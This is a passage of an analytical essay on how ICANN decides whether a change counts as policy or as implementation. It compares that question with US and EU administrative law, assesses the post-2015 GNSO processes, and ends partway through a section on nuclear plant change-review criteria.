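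Looking at how long a measure will last is a reasonable way to manage emergency measures but a poor way to choose a procedure. As ICANN (2014) explains, once the Board has adopted a GNSO policy and staff have implemented it, only a new PDP can amend it. A "P"olicy therefore lasts because it went through a PDP, so its long life can't also be the reason for using one. ICANN also has long-lived rules that never went through a PDP. ICANN's *Policy vs. Implementation* (2013) mentions vertical integration, or whether one company may own both a registry and a registrar. The GNSO had made no formal recommendation on it, so ICANN "identified a path forward".

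### The tests applied to the strawman

The table applies the five tests to three parts of the strawman, all of which staff adopted as implementation. Some of the answers are judgement calls.

| Test | 30 days' notice of sunrise | Claims period raised from 60 to 90 days | Trademark+50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it create new obligations? | Policy: registries must announce dates earlier | Unclear: an existing duty lasts longer | Unclear: an existing duty covers more names |
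| Is it within the direct control of ICANN or its contracted parties? | Implementation | Implementation | Implementation |
| Does it keep the intent of the adopted policy? | Implementation | Implementation | Disputed: the policy protects trademarks and free expression |
| Does it significantly affect the community? | Implementation | Disputed: costs to industry, more warnings to registrants | Disputed: depends on how many innocent buyers a notice deters |
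| Is it meant to last? | Implementation: applies only around each launch | Implementation: applies only around each launch | Implementation: applies only around each launch |

The obligations test would require a PDP for the 30-day notice, the only one of the three changes that plainly gives registries a new duty. Yet this was the easiest case, since hardly anyone minded the change and the Council called it implementation. The test also gives no clear answer on the hardest case, so it needs some revision.

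The Business Constituency's *Comments on Policy vs. Implementation* (2013) repair the new-obligations test by counting only "material new obligations". The constituency rightly thought that the best way to check a framework was to try it on a real example, so it worked through all four elements of the strawman and classified each as implementation. It argued that posting a notice online would cost a registry very little, and that registries would be preparing for their sunrise periods by then anyway. Another 30 days of Claims notices would use software that registries had already built and tested. Trademark+50 would produce the same notices from a larger list. Even Claims 2, which could run for up to another year, would impose no material obligation, it argued, because trademark owners would pay fees that could cover the cost.

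This result is suspiciously favorable to a group that had asked for stronger trademark protection. The constituency gave no cost figures and wrote only that there was "no reason to believe" the extra personnel costs of the longer Claims period would be material. It also counted only costs to registries and registrars. Someone who sees a notice and abandons a harmless name also loses something, but bears no "obligation" in the constituency's sense.

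Corwin's amendment changes the answer for Trademark+50. It would have treated any change to the Clearinghouse as policy if it could make a domain name more vulnerable to an arbitration case. Trademark+50 arguably qualifies, because a domain owner who had clicked past a warning might find it harder to prove good faith. The longer Claims period might qualify as well. The outcome therefore depends more on whose burdens count than on whether the test refers to "obligations" or "effects".

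Control and duration give the same answer for all three changes, so neither test can distinguish between the changes. Control is especially unhelpful for Trademark+50. In *A Follow-Up to Our Trademark Clearinghouse Meetings* (Chehadé, 2012), the chief executive reported that ICANN was negotiating with IBM to provide the database services and with Deloitte to validate the trademarks. ICANN could add names to a database that its own contractors ran, whatever effect those names had on other people. Someone could argue that each rule was lasting because it would apply to every new ending, but the duration test would then classify all three changes as policy.

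In the table, only intent and effect give Trademark+50 a stronger claim to be policy than the 30-day notice, and both depend on points already in dispute. On intent, Corwin quoted a letter to members of the US Congress in which ICANN's chief executive warned that extending the Clearinghouse to "any form of name" could expand rights beyond those in trademark law. Supporters of Trademark+50 could answer that it covered only names from earlier rulings, which is narrower than any form of name. On effect, nobody knew how many innocent buyers the notices would put off.

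### The problem of generality

The underlying trademark policy was a single sentence requiring that new domain names not infringe the existing legal rights of others. The trade news site Domain Incite quoted the sentence and asked, "How does one implement that?" The Business Constituency cited it for each of its four classifications. Supporters of the Limited Preventative Registration, which would have let trademark owners block names outright, also relied on it.

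A vague policy is compatible with more measures than a precise one, so people can present more of what they want as implementation. For example, adding 50 further names to the Clearinghouse looks like a detail under the GNSO's actual wording, but it would have contradicted a policy that said "the Clearinghouse shall contain exact matches only".

The GNSO's examples of legal rights included freedom of expression, so staff could have cited the 2008 policy just as easily to justify shortening the Claims period or abolishing the notices. When a policy permits both a measure and its opposite, it can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. Some of these choices are too minor to need a working group, such as whether to give 30 or 31 days' notice. But Trademark+50 favoured one group's rights over another's, so "it implements the 2008 policy" is a very weak reason for adopting it.

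Corwin made much the same argument about the blocking proposal. He accepted the general sentence but denied that anyone could turn it into a detailed mechanism without raising new policy questions. His rule was that citing a broad policy's general intent should not stop a later measure from counting as policy itself. This seems correct, but beyond the obligations and rights he had already listed, he gave no way to tell measures that raise serious new questions from those that merely fill in details.

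The answer also depends heavily on which earlier decision people compare the change with. The Board committee compared Trademark+50 with the 2008 sentence and found no conflict, while NCSG compared it with the exact-match rule and found a reversal. Both comparisons were accurate. The most specific decision that members had a real part in making would usually be a better baseline, because a later, more detailed compromise is better evidence of what they agreed to than a slogan they could all accept.

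The registries wanted to address the problem earlier in the process, by making recommendations "specific and concrete enough" for affected groups to see the likely range of implementations. Valideus, the Intellectual Property Constituency and Corwin wanted subject experts to join the PDP so that it could supply this detail. NCSG was less hopeful, because no policy can be strict enough to leave no room for interpretation. More detail also slows an already slow process, and members would spend some of their time settling details that never come up. Still, a one-sentence policy was clearly too short for a programme that had to define what the Clearinghouse would hold and who would get a warning.

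### Who decides what is "material"

NCSG objected to the vocabulary of the staff paper's draft framework, which relied on "materially", "significantly" and "substantial", and on a distinction between clarifying a requirement and creating one. NCSG accepted that some of these terms have known meanings in legal systems, but ICANN had no agreed meaning for them and no one to apply it. Parties often disagree about whether a change clarifies a requirement or creates a new one. The staff paper also included a question about whether a change would set a precedent. NCSG doubted that this would exclude much, since somebody will always find a precedent useful.

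The objection still applies to the 2015 report. The working group gave helpful examples of significant impacts, but it set no threshold and kept using "material changes" without defining it. ICANN could have filled part of the gap with a number, for instance by calling a cost material if it exceeded a certain share of a registry's revenue. That would have settled some of the Business Constituency's claims, but rights and deterred registrations have no comparable unit. For those, NCSG's question about who judges matters more than the definition.

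The Intellectual Property Constituency thought the argument over policy versus implementation was unlikely to be fruitful. Metalitz (2013), in *Comment of Intellectual Property Constituency*, placed most of ICANN's critical work in a "middle terrain" between very broad policy questions and narrow details for staff. He proposed standard procedures for that terrain and standing teams of experts and community members to oversee implementation. In his reply comments, he also wrote that the threshold for requiring a PDP must be "quite high" because the process was so slow. This makes the classification depend on the speed of the PDP, so a faster PDP would turn some implementation questions into policy questions even if the questions themselves stayed the same.

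Maria Farrell, replying to Olive on the Council's mailing list, called the implementation process a "black box" and worried that a few well-connected insiders could influence it. She wanted staff to publish the reasons for their implementation decisions and a register of the outsiders who had contacted them about each issue. These measures would probably take little work and would make the implementation label less alarming to those who lose when it is applied, but they would not help anyone decide whether to apply it.

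### Legislative and interpretive rules in US law

ICANN is a private non-profit corporation, so US and EU administrative law does not govern how it makes its rules. But courts in both places have decided similar disputes, and their rulings can be compared with the tests above.

Section 553 of the US Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency making a rule to publish a notice of the proposal, take written comments, consider them, and issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call a binding rule made this way a legislative rule. The section exempts interpretive rules, which explain what the agency thinks existing law already requires, and procedural rules, which cover how the agency runs itself and how people deal with it. It also exempts "general statements of policy", in which an agency tells the public how it expects to use its discretion.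 Classifying a statement as "policy" can therefore exempt it from consultation under this statute, whereas at ICANN the same classification can make consultation necessary.

The American line also separates less demanding procedures than ICANN's does, since Section 553 contains nothing like a PDP. ICANN's implementation route offers roughly notice and comment, so its staff treated Trademark+50 much as a US agency would treat a legislative rule.

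In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia tried to clarify the difference between legislative and interpretive rules, which it called "enshrouded in considerable smog", a phrase from earlier cases. A regulation made with notice and comment already required mine operators to report an occupational illness within ten days of its diagnosis. The agency then sent letters, without notice and comment, telling operators that an X-ray at or above a certain score on an international scale counted as a diagnosis of a dust disease such as silicosis. The mining companies argued that the letters were in fact legislative rules.

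Judge Stephen Williams, for the court, wrote that a rule is legislative if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Without the rule, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcing a duty or conferring a benefit?
2. Did the agency publish the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of such rules?
3. Did the agency explicitly invoke its general power to legislate?
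4. Does the rule effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

He illustrated the first question with a securities law that forbids certain dealings in shareholders' proxies only if they break the regulator's rules. Until the regulator writes a rule, nobody can violate that law, so a rule under it must be legislative. The mining letters were different, because operators already had a duty to report diagnoses. The court answered no to all four questions and upheld the letters as interpretive.

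Williams also wrote that a rule does not become an amendment merely because it draws "crisper and more detailed lines" than the text it interprets. If it did, an agency could only repeat its regulation or replace one vague phrase with another. He feared that agencies would then stop issuing guidance and decide case by case, which would leave the public with less warning. The same objection applies to requiring that every detail go back to ICANN's members.

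Other judges set a limit on this. In *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required animal enclosures to be structurally sound, and the department told its inspectors in an internal memorandum that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner could see no way to derive eight feet, rather than seven and a half or nine, from structural soundness, so he concluded that the department had made a legislative choice. He distinguished the mining case, where the agency could rely on established medical criteria for its number. The strawman's 90 days and 50 names seem closer to the fence height. By Posner's reasoning even the 30-day notice would need public comment, which again shows that the American threshold is much lower than ICANN's.

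Williams's fourth question bears most directly on Trademark+50. The change clearly amended the exact-match rule, so the answer under US law would depend on whether that rule was legislative. ICANN had developed the Guidebook through repeated public comment, and the Guidebook set conditions that applicants had to meet. A US court might well have treated it as legislative and required a new round of comments before any amendment. ICANN did hold a comment round, so its procedure would have been much easier to defend in a US court than against its own promise of bottom-up policy.

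American courts give less weight to effects than many people at ICANN wanted to. The District of Columbia court held in *American Postal Workers Union v. United States Postal Service* (1983) that a rule can have a substantial impact on people's rights and still be interpretive. It took a similar view of procedural rules in *JEM Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). The FCC had begun rejecting defective applications for radio licences without letting applicants correct them. An applicant could miss out on a licence as a result, but the court found that the rule was procedural because it changed how people had to apply but not the standards for judging applications.

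In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice and comment can also revise it without them. The Labor Department had told employers in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then told them the opposite in 2010 without notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment when an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine because the Administrative Procedure Act applies the same procedure to amending a rule as to making it.

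The logic of *Perez* supports the trademark owners' claim that a rule made without a PDP should not need one to change. But under the same logic, changing the exact-match rule would require another cross-GNSO team and another Council vote, since ICANN had made the rule that way. The Supreme Court also noted that an agency may have to give a fuller justification when people have seriously relied on its old position. Applicants had claimed that kind of reliance on the Guidebook, and ICANN's staff never explained why they changed their minds.

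The judges in the mining case decided for themselves how to classify the agency's document, rather than deferring to its label. However, an agency can influence two of the test's four answers, because it controls whether it publishes a rule in the Code and whether it invokes its legislative power. A year later, in *Health Insurance Association of America v. Shalala*, Williams limited the influence of publication by treating it as only slight evidence of what the agency intended. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court treated the 2010 document as interpretive because the parties had litigated the case on that basis, not out of deference to the agency's label. The Court declined to enter the debate about what "interpretive" means.

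Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result in *Perez* but saw a danger in it. Courts at the time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, so an agency could put a vague regulation through public comment and later fill the gaps with interpretations that bound people in practice. This gave agencies an incentive to write vaguely, since the vaguer the regulation, the more the agency could decide alone. The Supreme Court reduced that incentive in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) by limiting deference to regulations that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried the usual tools of interpretation.

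### Essential elements in EU law

The EU's distinction is closer to ICANN's, because it separates what the legislature must decide itself from what it may delegate to an executive. The legislature is normally the European Parliament together with the Council, where national ministers sit. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) reserves the "essential elements" of an area to them. They may let the European Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential elements of a law, but the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Either Parliament or the Council may keep the right to revoke the delegation or block a particular act.

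Article 291 covers implementing acts. Member states normally carry out EU law themselves, but when a law needs uniform conditions across the Union, it empowers the Commission, or occasionally the Council, to set them. Committees of national representatives supervise the Commission in this work, and Parliament has no veto. The choice between a delegated and an implementing act therefore changes who can stop the Commission, much as labelling a decision "policy" or "implementation" at ICANN changes who can stop the staff.

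In case C-355/10, *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice had to decide whether rules for sea patrols contained essential elements. The Schengen Borders Code, which governs the EU's external borders, allowed additional measures on surveillance as long as they affected only non-essential elements. The Council used that power to adopt rules for patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed border guards to stop, board and search ships, detain the people on board, and take them to a country outside the EU. The Council also included what it called guidelines on search and rescue and on where to land rescued people.

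The Court annulled the decision at Parliament's request. It held that a provision is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The rules required such choices because they had to balance conflicting interests and gave guards coercive powers over people. The possible interference with fundamental rights was also serious enough to require the legislature's involvement. The Court treated the "guidelines" as binding because the Council had made them part of the binding plan for each patrol. It left the rules in force until the legislature replaced them, so that patrols would not have to operate without rules.

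The judges gave the Council little deference. They held that decisions about which elements are essential must rest on objective factors that a court can review, not on the legislature's judgement alone. "Political choices" is nearly as vague as "material", and NCSG could have made the same complaint about it. The difference is that a court outside the dispute had the power to apply the phrase.

The Court deferred much more to the legislature in case C-427/12, *Commission v Parliament and Council* (2014). A regulation on biocides (products such as disinfectants and pest poisons) required the Commission to set, by implementing act, the fees that companies pay to the European Chemicals Agency. The Commission argued that this called for a delegated act because setting fees would supplement the regulation. The Court said that a delegated act supplements or amends the non-essential parts of a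 law, while an implementing act adds detail to what the law already contains. Since the two overlap, it left the choice to the legislature and reviewed it only for a manifest error. The regulation already required the fees to cover the agency's costs and to be lower for small businesses, among other principles, so the legislature could reasonably think that only detail remained.

ICANN's trademark sentence contained no such framework. If the policy had said who should receive warnings, about which kinds of name and for what purpose, it would have given staff a framework to add detail to, as the biocides regulation did for fees. The registries asked for something close to this in 2013. Trademark+50 might still not have been an essential element, because a notice that a buyer can click past interferes with rights far less than an armed patrol does. Thick Whois would have been a stronger candidate,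 because it concerned the contact details of millions of people.

The two rulings fit an explanation based on who gained from the label, though the Court did not give that explanation. In the patrols case, the Council had used the "non-essential" label to make rules without Parliament as co-legislator, and the Court checked the label closely. In the biocides case, Parliament and the Council had together chosen how to supervise another institution, and the Court mostly deferred to their choice. ICANN's staff were in the Council's position with Trademark+50, because calling it implementation let them make the decision. The committee that reviewed their choice belonged to the Board they worked for.

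## How ICANN has handled disputed issues since 2015

The GNSO Council's working group on policy and implementation met 52 times and mainly concluded that the distinction between the two mattered less than people had thought. After reviewing past disputes that the Council had handled with improvised procedures, its members decided that ICANN needed standard, efficient ways to deal with such issues, especially urgent ones, more than it needed to define each of them as policy or implementation. Konings records full consensus for the final report, which at ICANN means that nobody was still speaking against it at the end. This was quite an achievement, because trademark owners, registries, registrars and non-commercial users all attended regularly and had only just finished fighting over Trademark+50.

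In June 2015 the GNSO Council adopted the working group's three additional processes and its rules for Implementation Review Teams. Until then the policy development process (PDP) had been the Council's only formal process, and anything the Council produced outside it, such as its letter on Trademark+50, was only advice.

### Three new processes

The GNSO Input Process produces non-binding advice, usually on subjects such as ICANN's strategic plan that fall outside generic domain policy. Any Council member can start the process, and the recipient treats the advice like a public comment.

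The GNSO Guidance Process clarifies existing policy, or gives advice on it, without adding to the contractual obligations of registries and registrars. A team collects views from the stakeholder groups, publishes draft guidance for at least 30 days of comment, and sends a final report to the Council. The Board needs a two-thirds vote to reject guidance that the Council approves, as it does to reject a PDP recommendation backed by a supermajority.

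Like an ordinary PDP, the Expedited PDP can create new contractual obligations. The Council may use it only when someone has identified a narrow policy issue after the Board adopted a policy, or when earlier work, such as an unfinished PDP, has already produced extensive background information. The Expedited PDP therefore skips the issue report and the public comment on it, but otherwise follows the same steps as an ordinary PDP.

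The Council votes in two Houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for commercial and non-commercial users. A supermajority is two-thirds of each House, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other.

| | Input Process | Guidance Process | Expedited PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to start | None unless a member objects, then a majority of each House | Council vote; a Board request starts one unless a supermajority refuses | Supermajority |
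| Vote to approve | None unless a member objects, then a majority of each House | Supermajority | Same as an ordinary PDP |
| What the Board needs to reject the result | Nothing; the advice is not binding | More than two-thirds | More than two-thirds if a supermajority approved it, otherwise a majority |
| Can it bind registries and registrars? | No | No | Yes |
| Estimated days to a Council decision | 70 | 245 | 245 |

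The working group illustrated the Guidance Process with a letter from a Board committee about ".brand" domain endings, which companies run for their own trademarks. The committee asked whether an extra contract clause for these endings fitted the GNSO's policy, and gave the Council 45 days to answer or request more time. The example is awkward because the working group thought even the fastest Guidance Process would take 120 days to reach a Council vote. The group noted that an Implementation Review Team, had one existed, could have dealt with the question first.

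The old argument about labels has not entirely ended. To choose between guidance and an Expedited PDP, the Council has to decide whether a proposal would create new contractual obligations, and people can disagree about that as easily as they disagreed about "policy". But much less depends on the answer, because the working group estimated the same number of days for both processes at every stage, and a supermajority gives either result the same protection against the Board. A group that wants quick action therefore gains little by arguing for one process over the other, unless it needs the result to bind registries and registrars. It may still gain a lot by keeping an issue with the staff, because the Council then never votes on it.

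An Expedited PDP is also harder to start than an ordinary one, presumably because it skips the issue report. Starting one requires a supermajority, which needs at least a majority in both Houses, so registries and registrars can block it together. The member who proposed it can then move, at the same meeting, to start a Guidance Process instead, but the resulting guidance cannot bind registries or registrars.

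The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual internet users, had a broader version of this worry. In its *At-Large GNSO Policy & Implementation Initial Recommendations Report Workspace* (2015), ALAC supported the new processes in general but doubted that the GNSO could deal with issues where the public interest conflicted with what registries and registrars wanted. It wanted everyone affected to help resolve new policy issues that came up during implementation. Background notes on the same page, which the committee did not adopt, would have sent such issues to the Board rather than back to the GNSO Council.

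The committee also warned that referring issues back to the GNSO could make complex implementations take very long, and it asked for stress tests. The final report comes closest to providing them when it reworks three past issues as if the new processes had existed. These examples are poor stress tests because everything goes smoothly. No member objects to the Input Process, and the guidance passes with a supermajority.

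### How an objection reaches the Council

Implementation Review Teams, which check staff's plans against the policy, were optional before 2015. The Council now has to create one after the Board adopts a policy, except in unusual cases, such as when an existing team can take on the work. Anyone may join, and staff must invite everyone from the working group that wrote the policy. At least one of them should take part so that the team knows the reasons behind the wording. A staff project manager chairs the meetings, and the Council appoints a liaison. The team may not reopen the policy.

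To see how the 2015 rules handle a disagreement, suppose the GNSO has recommended that registrars warn customers "in good time" before a domain name expires.

1. Staff draft a rule that requires a warning seven days ahead. They send it to the review team with a deadline for comments.
2. A team member from a users' group objects that seven days is too short to count as "in good time", so the draft departs from the policy's intent.
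3. The project manager tries to resolve the disagreement and can ask the Council's liaison to help.
4. If that fails, the liaison consults the team and judges whether there is consensus for taking the issue to the Council.
5. If there is, the liaison informs the Council, which decides what to do. It can give the team and staff further guidance, or it can start a Guidance Process or a PDP.

The outcome depends mostly on the fourth step. The opponents of Trademark+50 had no procedure that could hold staff to the Council's view, even though a majority of the Council supported them. The user in this example has one, but can reach the Council by this route only if a team of volunteers agrees. If most of the people who attend are registrars who are happy with seven days, the objection will probably stop there. The user could still complain to the liaison and then to the Council's chair, involve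 ICANN's ombudsman, or repeat the objection when staff put the draft out for public comment.

Staff can still change details if they keep to the policy's intent, but they must tell the Council, which can challenge any change it thinks goes beyond that intent. If the GNSO attached implementation guidance to its policy, any change to that guidance goes to the Council or a body it names, and staff may not settle substantive policy questions themselves. Correcting a wrong cross-reference in the registrars' rule would clearly be a matter for staff. The choice between seven and thirty days is harder to classify, because a registrar would see it as a process detail, while a customer who has just lost a name would see it as the policy's main purpose.

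Staff have their own procedure for the same work, which they developed with the working group. Its five phases, as described in a 2019 draft revision of ICANN's *Consensus Policy Implementation Framework*, are prepare, plan, analyse and design, implement, and support and review. A member of the implementation staff follows the PDP from the start to spot practical problems before the policy is final. After the Board's vote, staff recruit the review team and publish a project plan. They then draft the contract language with the team, normally put it out for public comment, and ask for comments again if they change it materially. Registries and registrars get formal legal notice of the policy's effective date and a reminder 30 days before it. Throughout, staff are accountable to the Council for following the letter and intent of the recommendations.

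Under the draft, the last phase would include a staff report to the Council, normally three to five years after a policy took effect, measuring the policy against the objectives its working group had set. This would usefully add to the review team's work, since a team can ensure that staff carry out a policy faithfully without anyone learning whether the policy was good.

### How long the expedited process takes

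The Council had asked for a review of the 2015 recommendations within five years of their implementation. The staff's review, ICANN's *Final Policy Status Report on the Policy and Implementation Recommendations*, is dated February 2025, almost ten years after the Council adopted them. According to the report, expedited processes took an average of 504 days to produce a final report, compared with 1,829 days for ordinary ones.

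| Subject | Process | Days to final report |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the next round of new domain endings | Ordinary | 2,035 |
| Trademark protections, phase 1 | Ordinary | 1,741 |
| Remedies for intergovernmental organisations | Ordinary | 1,710 |
| Internationalised domain names, phases 1 and 2 | Expedited | 1,236 |
| Registration data, phase 2 | Expedited | 515 |
| Registration data, phase 2a | Expedited | 327 |
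| Remedies for intergovernmental organisations, follow-up | Expedited | 228 |
| Registration data, phase 1 | Expedited | 216 |

ICANN acknowledged that many things affect how long a policy takes, but thought leaving out the issue report, along with extra working practices in some cases, seemed to have helped. The figures are weak evidence even for this tentative conclusion.

The averages are not directly comparable because ICANN counted ordinary processes from the request for an issue report and expedited ones from their formal start. Among the older PDPs that Konings lists, the median time between those two steps was about 130 days, roughly a tenth of the gap between the averages. The different starting points therefore explain only a little of that gap.

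In May 2018, as new EU data protection law took effect, the Board adopted temporary rules on registration data, and the GNSO had a year to confirm or change them. The team handling this first expedited case had legal advice, outside facilitators, in-person meetings, and longer and more frequent calls than usual. Its members also formally represented their groups. The team delivered its report in about seven months, but there is no way to tell how much of that speed came from the expedited procedure. An ordinary PDP might have moved much faster with the same help and deadline.

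The way ICANN counted phases matters too. It treated the three phases on registration data as three processes, but combined the two phases on internationalised domain names, which use scripts such as Arabic or Chinese. If the registration data phases are added together, they come to about 1,000 days, and the average for the three expedited projects rises to around 820. (This uses 456 days for phase 2, the figure in ICANN's text, which fits the dates given there. The 515 in the table does not.)

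The comparison between expedited and ordinary policy development processes (PDPs) depends most on which ordinary ones are used. Konings gives dates for eleven earlier PDPs that had reached a final report by 2015. They averaged about 458 days from their formal start, which is also where ICANN started counting for the expedited ones. By that measure, the expedited processes have been slightly slower than the earlier ordinary PDPs.

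This doesn't show that the expedited procedure slows things down, because how long a PDP takes also depends on its subject. Five of the eleven older PDPs dealt with transfers of domain names between registrars, a fairly narrow subject, while the expedited procedure was used for registration data and internationalised names, which are large ones. The follow-up on remedies concerned how bodies such as UN agencies, which may have immunity from national courts, can act against domain names that misuse their names. The expedited team needed only 228 days, but an ordinary PDP had already spent 1,710 days on the subject.

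Expedited processes were meant for narrow subjects, and the 2015 time estimates depended on that. The working group found that it could drop only the issue report without harming due diligence, transparency or accountability. Yet it estimated 235 days to a final report, compared with a median of 578 for ordinary policy development processes. Dropping the issue report would save about 130 of the 343 days, and the rest had to come from easier subjects. In practice, most of the expedited work has been large in scope, and only the first registration data phase and the follow-up on remedies met the estimate.

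The averages also leave out the Board's vote and the implementation, which come after the final report. ICANN's published estimate for implementation alone is between two and just over four years. The first registration data team finished in February 2019, and six years later ICANN still listed the implementation of its policy as ongoing. ICANN listed eight review teams as having worked under the 2015 principles. Two had finished, one on thick Whois and one on a policy for transfers between registrars, while three were still working and three were on hold.

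### The Guidance and Input Processes in practice

By February 2025 the Council had used the Guidance Process once, for the programme that helps applicants who cannot afford the full cost of applying for a new domain ending. The Council started the process in August 2022 and approved the result in December 2023, after 483 days, compared with the 245 estimated in 2015. The Board then took 170 days to adopt the guidance, compared with an estimate of 135.

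Some of the delay arose because the team did not start its discussions until November 2022. It then kept to its own timetable, which had always aimed for December 2023. Staff were already preparing the programme and had expected guidance sooner. They thought that receiving it within nine months would have let them deliver a key part of the programme earlier. Each side had planned reasonably but without knowing the other's plans, an avoidable mistake in a process designed to support work already under way.

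The Council and the Board adopted all nine of the guidance team's recommendations, and people who commented on the review said the guidance had spared the staff and volunteers writing the programme's handbook some extra work. One recommendation set a minimum target that 0.5% of the new domain endings added in the next round should come from supported applicants. The team also told ICANN to set a minimum level of support for each applicant and to plan for a shortage of money, but it didn't say how because it considered those details outside its remit. Staff therefore had to fill in a fairly important detail, even though the Council had started the process to clarify the policy.

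Nobody had used the Input Process. The Council still gives non-binding advice, but through letters and "small teams" of Council members with a limited assignment. Some commenters wanted to retire the Input Process, while others thought the small teams were doing the same job under another name. I would not read much into its failure, and an outside organisation that borrows the model need not either, because people rarely need a formal procedure to give non-binding advice.

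### What the new rules have not settled

The first registration data team seems to have met its deadline partly by leaving hard questions for later. One was how quickly a registrar must respond to an urgent request for registration data, such as one from police who think someone's life is in danger. Another was how the new policy affected thick Whois, which had been through a full PDP only a few years before. ICANN reported that the review team had to discuss both questions at length and go back to the Council for help, and suggested that the rushed timetable might be the reason.

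The response time for urgent requests is more than an implementation detail, because it determines how much checking a registrar can do before disclosing someone's private information and how long the police have to wait for it. Members who cannot agree on it during a PDP are unlikely to find agreement easier afterwards, in a team that is not supposed to make policy. ICANN proposed guidelines to stop teams from deferring critical issues and to make them state which existing policies they mean to change. These would probably help with thick Whois, where the main problem was unclear wording. They would do less for urgent requests, because a team with a fixed deadline and no agreement has to leave something out.

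Unclear wording also makes a policy hard to enforce. ICANN's compliance staff have trouble enforcing duties to act "reasonably", and even deadlines in "business days", which vary between countries. The framework has no procedure for a policy that the Board has approved but staff cannot enforce.

Registries and registrars attend review team meetings regularly, and other groups attend much less often. Registries and registrars have good reason to attend, because they will have to change their systems, and their technical knowledge is useful. But their regular attendance gives them more influence over whether an objection reaches the Council, which is close to what ALAC feared in 2015. Review team members also do not have to speak for their stakeholder groups. Staff have sometimes worked out a proposal with a team, published it for comment, and only then learned that a group with a member on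 the team disagreed with it.

For the next round of new domain endings, ICANN is trying a different kind of review team. Anyone can still take part, but stakeholder groups and advisory committees also appoint members to speak for them. This should reduce surprises at the comment stage. It won't help much if the appointed members lack time to attend, and civil society volunteers usually have less time than people whose employers send them.

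People also use implementation to reopen arguments they lost during the PDP. The 2015 rules forbid this unless circumstances have changed or new information is available, but a determined group can usually find some new information. ICANN listed reopened arguments as one possible cause of long implementations, along with unclear policies and the work of settling technical details. It had no data on how much time each takes and proposed to collect some. Until it does, nobody can say whether review teams mostly waste time on old disputes or repair policies that were too vague to carry out.

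One commenter wanted review teams to watch for flaws in the policy itself. A related suggestion was that the teams track what became of minority views, but staff were wary because others might accuse the teams of reopening closed discussions. That concern is fair, but a team that finds a policy is bad, rather than badly implemented, has no clear way to act on what it has learned.

Some disputes have no clear route to a decision. The staff's framework lets a review team go to the Council if it thinks a draft is inconsistent with the policy. The framework does not specify when to involve the Council, or who has the final word, if members disagree about something else, such as how to apply the GNSO's implementation guidance or what to do when two recommendations seem to conflict. The GNSO's guidelines for review teams are broader, covering any disagreement about the approach that staff propose.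 But ICANN found them too general to help staff or the liaison in real cases, and suggested merging them into the framework. Staff also have no route of their own when they have a concern that neither the review team nor the liaison shares.

The framework has proved difficult to fix. Staff and the Council last amended it in 2018. The 2019 draft would have added an amendment procedure, under which minor changes would pass if the Council didn't object within two months and major changes would need its consent. As of February 2025, the Council had not approved that draft, so there was still no agreed procedure for amending the framework.

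The Board exposed another gap in November 2024, when it reversed its adoption of recommendation 20.6 of the policy for the next round of new endings. The recommendation would have let applicants competing for the same ending change their applications to form a joint venture. The two-thirds rule protects a recommendation when the Board first decides whether to adopt it, but the framework has no procedure for reversing an adoption later.

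A Board sometimes has good reason to reverse part of a policy, because laws and technology can change while staff are still working on the details. But working group members accept a compromise as a package, and if the Board later removes one part, some of them may be left with a deal they would never have accepted. The Council has promised to develop a process for such reversals, which both the Council and the Board must approve before it enters the framework.

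## Rules that decide which safety changes need outside approval

The operator of an American nuclear plant screens nearly 500 proposed changes a year for each reactor, from replacement pumps to rewritten procedures. It can't wait for a regulator to review them all, and few people would want it to decide them all alone. Makers of medical software and aircraft have the same problem. Companies in all three industries deal with a government agency rather than a membership like ICANN's, but someone still has to classify each change before anyone is certain what it will do.

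### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. An operator needs a licence amendment for any significant change, and the NRC has wide discretion to define "significant". It does so in section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The operator must compare each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyses how they would perform in accidents. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, contains eight criteria. These are review triggers, stated conditions under which a decision goes to a body other than the one proposing it.

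Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator wants to replace an emergency cooling pump. According to the safety analysis report, the old pump reaches full flow in 10 seconds. The new one takes 14. The operator would follow four steps, which the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016) describes:

1. **Applicability review.** Staff at the plant check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, or falls under a more specific regulation. Here the specifications require a working pump but give no start time, so the change moves on. If they gave 10 seconds, the operator would already need an amendment.
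2. **Screening.** Staff consider whether the change adversely affects what the equipment is designed to do. A new pump with the same performance would drop out at this point, with a written reason as long as its safety significance deserves. The slower pump goes on to the next step.
3. **Evaluation.** Staff compare the change with the eight criteria in writing. If it meets any of them, the operator must get a licence amendment before installing the pump.
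4. **Documentation and reporting.** If it meets none, the operator can install the pump, but has to keep the evaluation and send the NRC a summary.

| Would the change… | The slower pump |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent? | No: the pump starts only after an accident has begun |
| 2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | No, if it is about as reliable as the old pump |
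| 3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse? | No, if the calculated release of radiation barely changes |
| 4. do the same for an analysed malfunction? | No, on the same condition |
| 5. create the possibility of a different type of accident? | No |
| 6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | No, unless the new pumps share software that could stop them all |
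| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No, if the metal around the fuel stays below its temperature limit |
| 8. depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report? | No, if engineers repeat the original calculation |
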